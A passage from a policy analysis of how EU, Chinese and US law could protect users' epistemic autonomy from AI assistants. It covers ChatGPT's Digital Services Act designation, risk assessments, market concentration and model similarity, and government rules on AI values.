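OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September, a rise of 17%.

The harder question was whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's brief reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets the definition because it responds to users' prompts, sometimes by searching the web. ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, where the only other search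 engines were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and given OpenAI four months to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI said it was preparing to comply (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published an assessment and was not yet required to.

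Other assistants can come under the Act as part of a larger service. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. The Commission is investigating Grok as part of X, which was already subject to the rules. A popular assistant that neither searched the web nor belonged to a larger service might not be subject to them at all.

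### Whether ordinary conversation counts

If the woman deciding about her father's care asks ChatGPT what local care homes charge, it will probably search the web. If she then asks whether it would be wrong to move him against his wishes, it will probably answer without searching. On a narrow reading, the Act covers only the first answer, although the second is far more likely to affect her values.

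Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some of ChatGPT's users use its search function. The designation does not seem to separate search from ChatGPT's other functions, and the Commission has not said how it will treat the other functions. Limiting the designation to search would have a precedent, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging.

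Lorente and Gardhouse argue for a broader reading, in which ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers without running a search, because it takes a question on any subject and returns information learned largely from the web. The Act, however, counts a search engine's users by whether they saw "indexed" information, and a language model keeps no index of web pages. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that what the service does for people should matter more than how it stores information. They add that ChatGPT searches automatically, on 46% of queries by one estimate, so users cannot choose which rules apply to them.

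Vermeulen and Lemoine make a simpler argument. Article 34 covers a service and its "related systems", and the chat function could be a related system of the search function. This seems more convincing because it doesn't require stretching the meaning of "search" to include moral advice. There is also a practical reason to treat the two functions together, since the same model can produce both kinds of answer and a slant in one is likely to appear in the other.

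The Act's usefulness for epistemic autonomy depends largely on how this dispute over scope is resolved. An assessment limited to search would cover which sources ChatGPT cites and how it summarises them. That matters for elections and the press, but it leaves out conversations about family, illness and right and wrong, where people are most likely to defer to ChatGPT. OpenAI will decide the scope first, when it writes its assessment, and the Commission can then accept or challenge that decision.

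### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026 to people on its free and Go plans. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT initially chose them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. OpenAI says the advertisements are clearly labelled, appear separately from the answers and do not influence them.

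Under Article 39, OpenAI will have to keep a public archive of these advertisements. The archive must show each advertisement's content, who placed it, when it ran, how many people it reached and how the advertiser targeted it, and keep this information for a year after the advertisement last runs. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failures in its advertisement archive. OpenAI must also include its advertising system in its risk assessment.

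The archive could show a researcher that an insurer was targeting conversations about death, but not what ChatGPT had said just before the advertisement appeared. In the e-book experiment described earlier, the chatbot promoted sponsored titles in its own words, and labelling them made little difference. It is therefore more important to check OpenAI's claim that advertising does not affect ChatGPT's answers. An auditor could do this by asking ChatGPT the same questions with advertising switched on and off and comparing the replies.

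PPC Land lists two further advertising duties. Companies must tell users who paid for an advertisement and why they are seeing it, and must not use profiling to target minors. Articles 26 and 28, which contain these duties, cover online platforms, but the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. Article 25, on manipulative interfaces, also covers online platforms.

Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT partly a platform, because paying users can publish customised versions of it that any registered user can find. If the Commission agreed, the platform duties might apply to those versions, but probably not to ordinary private conversations.

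### What earlier assessments have shown

Social networks, online shops and search engines have been assessing their own risks under the Act since 2023. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2023) observed that the Act listed many ways to reduce risks but was "remarkably quiet" about how to assess them. The companies therefore devised their own methods and published their first reports in November 2024.

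TikTok's reports are the most relevant to AI assistants because they deal with harm that accumulates from individually harmless items. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the company's 2025 report. TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that watching many similar videos can harm well-being even when each video complies with its rules. But it rated these risks together with others, such as extended use and dangerous challenges, in one broad category. It rated the category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, without explaining how much of either rating came from its recommendations.

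The evidence for the lower rating was weak. TikTok's main safeguard spreads out similar videos that its rules permit, but the report did not specify how much repetition the safeguard still allowed. To show that the risk had fallen, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke the rules, which do not measure how often people still saw permitted videos in long sequences. It also counted how many people used its protective tools instead of measuring whether the tools helped.

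On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither assessed nor reduced this risk adequately. TikTok can still contest the finding. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok contested an earlier finding about addictive design, calling it "categorically false".

Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found similar weaknesses in what the second round of reports said about elections and public debate. They concluded that the system will struggle to protect democracy unless later reports include measurable information and more rigorous evaluation. Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports do not establish whether companies are keeping people safe.

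In their 2025 reports most companies treated AI as an emerging threat, but in 2026 they considered its role in many kinds of harm. Google, for example, added the risks that people turn to AI with thoughts of suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Companies have also begun to compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. This suggests that official guidance can make the reports more specific, and the Commission could write similar guidance for assistants.

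A company can identify a risk without reducing it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports.

In May 2026, two years after designating the online shop Temu under the Act, the Commission also fined it €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. The Commission can therefore punish a poor assessment, but the clearest cases so far have involved harms that are much easier to recognise than a change in values.

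### Access for researchers

Outside researchers could check a company's claims if they had its data. AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI search summaries take readers away from news sites. ChatGPT's designation gives researchers the same right to request data from OpenAI.

Chatbots are harder to study than social networks. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) explains that researchers can observe what a social network shows people, at least on public profiles, but only the user and the company can see a private conversation with a chatbot. Article 40 also gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly available data, but ChatGPT has little such data beyond its customised versions. Most useful research would need internal data, which may be slow to obtain. Applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that Germany's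 regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI could protect users' privacy with a tool that shows researchers only totals, like the one Anthropic gave to outside teams. Under the Act, researchers' access would not depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, although the company could still object on grounds of privacy and trade secrets.

### A sketch of an assessment of users' values

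The table outlines what OpenAI could include in an assessment of how ChatGPT affects its users' values, and which parts would lack an agreed measure.

| Part | What the assessment could contain | What has no accepted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | ChatGPT's answers move users towards one side of open moral questions | How severe a given shift is |
| Measure | The slant of its answers to a fixed set of questions, and changes in users' views over several months | What a balanced answer is, and how values change over years |
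| Baseline | The views of similar people who still have the previous model | What users would value if they had never used AI |
| Mitigation | It asks for the user's view and gives the best opposing case before advising | Whether this improves moral reasoning |
| Audit test | The auditor repeats the measurements with its own questions, with and without the mitigation | How large a remaining shift is acceptable |

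OpenAI could measure the hazard more precisely than academics can. By the earlier survey calculation, detecting a shift of half a percentage point on an evenly divided question takes about 157,000 people in each group, which is enormous for a university survey but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Such a small shift would be worth measuring, because half a percentage point of 185.6 million people is about 930,000 people.

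The survey could use the staggered release suggested earlier, in which a randomly chosen group gets a new model first. This would miss any shift that both the old and new models cause. Taking part would have to be voluntary, and OpenAI should keep the answers from the teams that train its models or sell its advertising.

TikTok's report shows which evidence to avoid when assessing the mitigation. If the hazard is a slant in permitted answers, the number of replies OpenAI blocked for breaking its rules doesn't measure it. The number of people who switched on a feature that presents opposing arguments isn't enough either. The assessment would have to show that users who received the opposing case shifted less in one direction, or could give better reasons for their views. The auditor should also keep its questions secret, because a company could train a model to look balanced on questions it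 knew in advance.

The missing severity scale is the hardest problem, because under Article 34 a company must judge how serious each risk is. If ChatGPT moved support for euthanasia by half a point, a rating of "low" or "high" would depend largely on what the assessor thought about euthanasia and about influence in general. It would be more honest to publish the size and direction of the shift without a rating, so that others could debate what it meant. The other gaps are less serious, because an imperfect measure repeated for every model could still reveal a sudden change.

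### Self-grading, slow reports and lawful speech

Companies have an interest in rating themselves favourably. In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images easier to create, but treats this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere, while the Commission is investigating images made by X's own chatbot. Auditors provide some check. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not introducing age verification across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had still not changed its position, so a critical audit accomplishes little unless the Commission acts on it.

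An auditor is also of limited use where no standard exists. It can check whether OpenAI ran the survey it described, but not whether half a point is acceptable. The objection that companies grade themselves is therefore more serious for assessments of values than for assessments of, say, counterfeit goods.

Yearly reports are too slow for products that change as often as AI assistants. The first companies designated under the Act published their first reports 19 months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first report would appear around the end of March 2028 and describe risks assessed more than a year earlier. Investigations typically take another 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

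The duty to assess important new features before launch could help if the Commission counted a new model as one. OpenAI could then run the fixed set of questions before every major release, publish the results promptly, and leave the slower surveys for the annual report. Delay matters less for a shift that builds up over decades, provided the company keeps its results comparable from year to year.

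The most serious objection concerns free speech. "Negative effects on civic discourse" could describe lies about a polling station, but also good arguments for a view that officials dislike. A company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover might make its assistant evasive on every contested subject, which would leave users with less help in thinking those subjects through. American officials already accuse the EU of restricting free speech through the Act.

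The Commission makes this worse because it is a political body as well as the enforcer, and Verfassungsblog suggests considering independent oversight for that reason. A political enforcer could be tempted to push for an assistant to favour its policies, or to drop a justified case under pressure from Washington.

The Commission could reduce the danger by writing guidance about methods, not about what users ought to believe. It could require OpenAI to test for slant, publish the questions after each test and explain any large shift. Someone would still have to choose the questions and decide what a balanced answer looks like. But critics could challenge those choices if they were public, which they cannot do when a company makes them privately during training.

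## Rules that keep AI providers diverse

If people used many assistants with different slants, nobody would have to decide what a balanced answer looks like. One assistant's slant against eating animals would partly offset another's slant in favour of it, and neither would move the whole population very far. Competition law and media law could help keep such a market going. But these laws mostly affect the number of providers, and slants offset each other only to the extent that the providers' models differ.

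### How slants cancel

Suppose an assistant's slant on eating animals shifts the average opinion of its users by some number of points, in a direction that nobody can predict. If these shifts average zero across possible assistants and have a standard deviation of s, then the net push on the whole population has a standard deviation of:

s × √(r + (1 − r)H)

H, the sum of the squared market shares, measures how concentrated the market is. It is 1 with a single provider and 0.2 with five equal ones. The variable r is the correlation between any two providers' slants. It is 0 if the slants are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

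The formula comes from the usual rule for the variance of a weighted average. The providers' separate slants contribute s² × H, where H is the sum of the squared shares. Each pair of providers adds r × s² times twice the product of their shares. The shares add to 1, so these doubled products total 1 − H.

If s is 4 points, a single provider would typically push the population by about 4 points. Five equal providers with unrelated slants would push it by about 1.8 points (0.45s), but by about 3.3 points (0.82s) if their slants had a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, even a thousand providers would push it by about 3.1 points, because the slant their assistants share does not cancel out.

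Different assistants' slants cancel only when averaged across users. Each user still gets the full slant of their own assistant, so provider diversity does little for a person who consults one assistant about everything. Diversity mainly preserves disagreement, since people's friends and colleagues will have been pushed in other directions and may point out what they have missed.

### How concentrated the market is

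In 2026, ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (Monavista Daily, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Gemini at 27.7%, Claude at 10.3% and every other assistant below 5%. These shares give an H of about 0.31, roughly what three equal providers would give.

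The market looks far more concentrated when measured by sessions. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of website and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions Across Six* (2026). That gives an H of about 0.67. Sensor Tower's shares appear to be based on active users, so someone who opens Claude once a month counts as much as someone who opens ChatGPT every hour. Sessions are probably a better guide to influence, although they may miss conversations with assistants built into phones and other software.

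The table shows the typical net push in each market as a multiple of s.

| Market | H | Unrelated slants (r = 0) | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One provider | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares of sessions, September 2026 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Shares of users, June 2026 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Five equal providers | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Twenty equal providers | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

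If user shares are the right measure, similarity between models matters more than their number. Halving the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce the push from 0.85s to 0.72s, a larger reduction than any number of extra providers could achieve at a correlation of 0.6. If session shares are the right measure, ending ChatGPT's lead would still help considerably. Splitting the market equally among five providers would reduce the push from 0.93s to 0.82s, while halving the correlation would reduce it only to 0.88s.

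### How similar the models are

Economists have studied the danger of everyone relying on the same system, which they call algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. A shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker, but it makes them all fail on the same cases, and society can end up worse off than with independent evaluators, even if each of those is noisier.

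There is some evidence that language models produce a narrower range of content than people do. In one example from *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), AI-written book reviews were overwhelmingly positive, and their average sentiment varied much less from book to book than that of the original reviews. According to the paper, narrowness can still be useful when it reflects the best of what people have written.

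*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known case that different models also resemble one another. In its main example, models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined those answers in several ways and found that they do not form just two clusters. They also criticised the original paper for comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because answers to the same question will be more alike whoever writes them. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

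Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, explains why such disputes are hard to settle. A claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. For example, if two models both correctly name the capital of France, this is not a worrying sign that they lack independence.

Models' errors might be a better test, since there are many ways to be wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. It also notes signs that some of the answers were in the models' training data.

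These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. A better baseline would be the correlation between human forecasters who worked separately on the same questions.

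Moral slants are harder to compare because open questions have no known answers. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues described earlier, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal values such as success, which hints that their slants are similar. But no estimate of r for moral slants seems to have been published, so the values of 0.6 and 0.8 in the table are only illustrations. A regulator could estimate r by asking every major assistant the same open questions and checking whether they lean the same way relative to a representative sample of people.

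Some of the similarity between models may be avoidable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases, so diversity does not always reduce accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting alone reliably made models' answers more varied.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act is the EU's main law for opening up markets that a few technology companies control. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach users. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), there were seven gatekeepers in April 2026, including Google's parent company Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

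The law applies only to listed types of service, such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that a chatbot company can't become a gatekeeper, however large it grows, unless its product fits one of these types. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* reports an argument that chatbots are not virtual assistants, because the legal definition covers software that gives access to other services or controls connected devices, whereas a chatbot's main purpose is to answer people directly.

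That argument gets weaker as assistants start to book taxis and order food, because they then give access to other services. The Commission had not designated any virtual assistants by April, but said it would assess whether some AI services should count. It might also treat ChatGPT as a search engine, as it already has under the Digital Services Act. So the law may cover the largest assistants without an amendment, if the Commission chooses to designate them.

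Designation could lead to choice screens, which ask people to pick a provider instead of giving them a default. The Commission's *DMA Review* reports that smaller browsers and search engines such as Ecosia and DuckDuckGo gained users after choice screens appeared, and that some reported significant growth in France and Germany. This is encouraging, but a small company can grow quickly without much reducing the market leader's share.

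### Access to Android and WhatsApp

The European Commission has already used the Digital Markets Act to help assistants that compete with Google's. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, and Google reserves many of Android's most useful features for Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 features to competitors for free. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, people will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice, let it see what is on their screen and have it act in other apps, if they consent.

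Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of these changes. By August 2028, a phone must also be able to listen for several assistants at once. This requirement may matter more for epistemic autonomy than the rest of the decision, because it would make a second opinion as easy to get as the first. The woman deciding about her father's care could ask two assistants the same question and see where they disagreed.

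Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, called the draft measures "substantive and well-targeted" and expected them to prevent a monopoly if the Commission enforced them as drafted. The final version is weaker. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that five of the features now require certification, including screen automation and access to data from other apps. These are among the features a competitor needs most. Google will run the certification process or approve the bodies that do, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has evidence that the assistant is harming users.

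A second order requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with a search function are eligible to receive this data. Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026) reports that Google is challenging both orders in court and argues that sharing the data could expose people's private searches.

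Some of these measures could increase the number of assistants while making them more alike. Competitors will be able to build on Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone, so an assistant with another company's brand might still have Google's slant. Search companies that all learn from Google's data might also rank information in similar ways. The Android decision also lets competitors run their own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's, which would do more to make assistants independent. When regulators measure concentration, they should count underlying models as well as brands.

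The orders do not cover iPhones. The Commission's earlier decision on Apple's operating system mainly helps makers of devices such as smartwatches, so opening iPhones to other assistants on the same terms would probably require a new decision.

In the WhatsApp case, the Commission relied on ordinary competition law. A change to Meta's terms had shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and Meta later offered to let them back in for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta plans to appeal. Meta objects that some of the world's largest companies will now get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over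 AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

The order shows that the Commission can act before competitors leave a market, but it is temporary and covers one app. The Digital Markets Act already requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging services. Extending that requirement to cover AI assistants would give them lasting access without a separate investigation of each messaging company.

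### Taking chat history and memory elsewhere

People may stay with an assistant because it has information about them that its competitors lack. Someone who has discussed their health, work and family with ChatGPT for five years would have to start again with Claude, so they might stay even after coming to distrust ChatGPT's advice. Switching becomes harder the longer the transition lasts, because people build up more of this history.

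The Digital Markets Act lets people transfer data such as their Google searches, Amazon purchases and Facebook posts, and about 40 companies have built services that use this right. The Act applies only to gatekeepers' designated services, so it does not cover conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a broader right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. That should include the messages they typed to an AI assistant, but probably not all of the assistant's "memory", the notes it has compiled about them, because the right does not extend to a company's own inferences.

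To make switching assistants practical, lawmakers would have to include what an assistant remembers about its user in data portability rules, require a common format, and make companies send the data directly to a competitor if the user asks. Designating an assistant under the Digital Markets Act would achieve part of this.

Moving a memory can also carry over the old assistant's slant. If that slant had led it to conclude that the woman puts her father's safety above his wishes, the new assistant would start from that conclusion. Users should therefore be able to read and edit the notes before moving them, or move only their own messages.

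### Media-pluralism law

Democracies have long limited the power of any one owner over newspapers and broadcasting, for much the same reason they might want several AI providers. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires EU countries to assess whether media mergers would significantly harm pluralism or editorial independence. From May 2027 it will also give people a right to change the default settings on devices and interfaces that control access to audio and video programmes.

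Neither rule fits AI assistants well. The Act defines a media service by its provider's editorial responsibility for programmes or press publications, and an AI company would deny that it has such responsibility for its model's answers. The merger rule also doesn't cover a company that grows by attracting users. To cover assistants, lawmakers would have to extend the rules to services that regularly answer questions about public affairs, and allow a review when one of them passes a certain share of use, even without a merger.

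Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since 2020, comes closer. It regulates "media intermediaries", such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other people's journalism. Those with more than a million monthly users in Germany must explain the main criteria by which they select and rank content, and the most influential must not systematically disadvantage particular news sources without good reason. An assistant that lists news articles could count as an intermediary. One that blends them into a single answer is a less clear case, because the treaty excludes services that combine the material into a product of their own. The German states could settle this by adding AI-generated summaries to the definition.

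Even then, the treaty would do more to protect news organisations from unfair treatment than to protect users from slanted answers. ChatGPT would comply if it cited every newspaper fairly, even if its answers favoured one side on euthanasia.

German broadcasting law offers a more useful model. It has long presumed that a company has dominant power over public opinion once its channels reach 30% of the television audience. A similar threshold for assistants would apply to ChatGPT on either measure of its market share. Crossing it should trigger further duties, such as offering users a second assistant's answer, rather than an automatic break-up, because a company can reach 30% simply by having the best product.

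### Making assistants differ

None of these laws requires assistants to differ from one another. A government could encourage independence through its own purchases, for example by buying different models for different schools and hospitals. It could fund assistants that developers train separately, on different data and with feedback from different groups. It could also require every product to name its underlying model, so that people who want a second opinion do not unknowingly ask the same model twice. These steps would not require a regulator to decide which views an assistant should express.

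### Choosing an assistant that agrees

More choice could make it easier for people to find an assistant that flatters their views. Suppose one group rates a policy at 40 out of 100 on average and an equally large group rates it at 60. One assistant lowers its users' ratings by 4 points and the other raises them by 4. If people choose between the assistants at random, the groups' averages stay at 40 and 60. If each group picks the assistant that agrees with it, the averages become 36 and 64. The population average is 50 in both cases, so the formula would show no net push, but in the second case the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 28.

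This is a serious weakness of relying on diversity alone, but a monopoly would not prevent it, because a single sycophantic assistant can agree with each user separately. Competition at least lets people switch to a better assistant if they can recognise one. Published tests of how often each assistant flatters its users would help, and a second opinion would be more useful if it came from an assistant the user had not chosen for its views.

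### Splitting the public debate

People who rely on different assistants might also stop sharing the facts they need for a common debate. If one assistant said that a vaccine was safe and another that it was dangerous, their users could hardly discuss vaccination policy. The evidence that models are similar makes this less worrying for now, since models that make the same errors presumably give people much the same picture of the world. But any success in making models more independent would increase the risk of a split.

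On questions that people can check, AI assistants should converge on the truth, and the best way to achieve that is to cite sources that users of other assistants can also read. On open moral questions, varied answers are an advantage, provided people still meet others who disagree with them. Assistants could help with this by mentioning when other assistants tend to answer differently. Schools, public broadcasters and elections would still give people subjects in common, as they did when towns had several competing newspapers.

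### Supervising more providers

Every additional provider is another company that a regulator has to inspect and that might cut corners on safety. This concern is real in the Android case, because an assistant that can read a phone's screen and operate its apps could do a lot of damage. The Commission responded by allowing certification for the most sensitive features, but it left much of the control with Google, which competes with the companies seeking approval. An independent certifier could apply the same safety standards without that conflict of interest.

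The formula also suggests that a society doesn't need many providers. If their slants are unrelated, going from one provider to five equal ones reduces the typical push by 55%. Going from five to twenty reduces it by only another 22 percentage points, or by about 4 points if the slants have a correlation of 0.6. A regulator could get much of the available benefit from five to ten independent developers, which is few enough to supervise closely. Small businesses could still build many products on those developers' models, and safety rules for the models would then apply to all of those products.

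## The objection that safeguards become paternalism or value control

Supervising AI developers gives the supervisor some power over what the developers' assistants tell people. Someone has to define manipulation, healthy reflection and a worrying shift in values, and whoever does so gains influence over what people come to believe. More effective safeguards would make this power more valuable. A government that disliked a growing movement could call its arguments manipulation and its success a harmful value shift. Officials might believe this, which would make the abuse harder to recognise.

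Critics can mean three things by this objection. The first is paternalism, which overrides an adult's choice to take advice from whatever source they like. The second is value control, in which a state or company steers opinion in the name of protecting it. The third is status quo bias, which treats present values as the healthy ones and so blocks moral progress. A well-meaning regulator could be guilty of paternalism or status quo bias without wanting to control anyone.

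China and the United States have both written rules about the values of AI systems, so there is some evidence of what happens when governments try to control those values.

### China's rules on values and emotions

China's 2023 measures on generative AI, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Article 4 bans content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. The same article requires precautions against discrimination, a requirement that would be ordinary in a European law.

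Regulators test chatbots' answers to political questions. The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that a chatbot must refuse fewer than 5% of them, so it can't avoid politics. This is closer to steering opinion than a ban on certain topics would be, because the chatbot has to give an answer the regulators accept.

The results can be hard for users to notice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but substantial evidence that the model suppressed critical language and replaced it with framing that matched the official position. In a study reported by Euronews (2026), chatbots omitted China's internet firewall from an answer and said that the authorities "manage the internet in accordance with the law". Someone who had never heard of the firewall would have no reason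 to suspect that anything was missing.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. Western and Russian models, like Chinese ones, refused to answer or left out information, mostly in ways tailored to each provider's domestic audience. The results do not show that governments ordered the Western omissions.

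In July 2026, China added rules for AI companions and other services that offer continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Article 8 bans emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. It also bans "excessively catering to users", which is close to a ban on sycophancy. But the same article bans content that violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", a label Chinese officials use for accounts of the past that challenge the Communist Party's. The same authorities enforce all these bans, so a company that wants their approval for its safeguards also has to satisfy them on ideology.

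The new rules exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, but several large companies may have withdrawn more than they needed to. Doubao, an assistant with 382 million monthly users, and its competitor Qwen removed their customisable characters on the day the rules took effect. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (宋 and 温, 2026), the law professor Xue Jun said that companies preferred to suspend these features because nobody could say exactly what counts as emotional interaction. The maximum fine is only about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a service to close.

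The rules responded to real harms. According to *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026), before the rules took effect, reporters had found companion apps with sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap. An analyst quoted in the article said that a campaign in Shanghai had removed 14,000 AI characters that broke the rules.

But the withdrawals also affected adults who had chosen their companions. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a 24-year-old student, Li, who had talked to a Doubao character for more than five hours a day. Li said it had helped her out of self-doubt, and objected that the company had ended the relationship without considering users' rights. Another woman, Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character she modelled on her ex-boyfriend. She became addicted and found it harder to move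 on, yet she would gladly pay to have the feature back. Paternalists could cite Chen as someone who needed protection, but a rule that protected her by removing her character also removed the one that Li said had helped her.

### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. Taken alone, these principles would appeal to many people who want to protect epistemic autonomy.

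However, the order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and includes in it the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. How far unconscious bias affects behaviour is partly a scientific question. A model that described the research accurately could meet the order's truthfulness requirement and still look ideological to the official buying it.

The government's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is milder. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless the government extends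 it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance doesn't forbid agencies from buying any particular model.

Agencies have since turned the principles into contract terms. The Department of Energy issued instructions in May 2026, and the Pentagon followed in October with templates for its buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, removed most references to the principles after two rounds of public comment but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people" (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

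This record is mostly paperwork, so it is too early to say whether the order has changed how any model answers. The order could affect people outside government if developers adjusted one model for all customers instead of maintaining a separate federal version.

A large buyer can also pressure a developer without any rule about values. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that the administration had acted unlawfully in trying to punish and ban Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). An appeals court upheld a parallel measure the following month. The dispute concerned military use and surveillance, but a government could apply similar pressure over a model's moral or political answers.

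### The right to hear what an AI says

Free-speech law could restrain both paternalism and value control by governments. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects AI output because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies have a right to make editorial choices when they train their models.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which the American think tank AEI cites, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court protected people's right to receive this information even though the law had not banned it. The earlier proposal that people should decide in advance which subjects an assistant may argue about is similar. A company could offer this choice freely, but a government that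 imposed it might violate the First Amendment.

Without such protection, a government could dictate how chatbots answer political questions. Branum, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, gives the example of a law that would let chatbots recognise only two genders, or only marriages between people of the same race.

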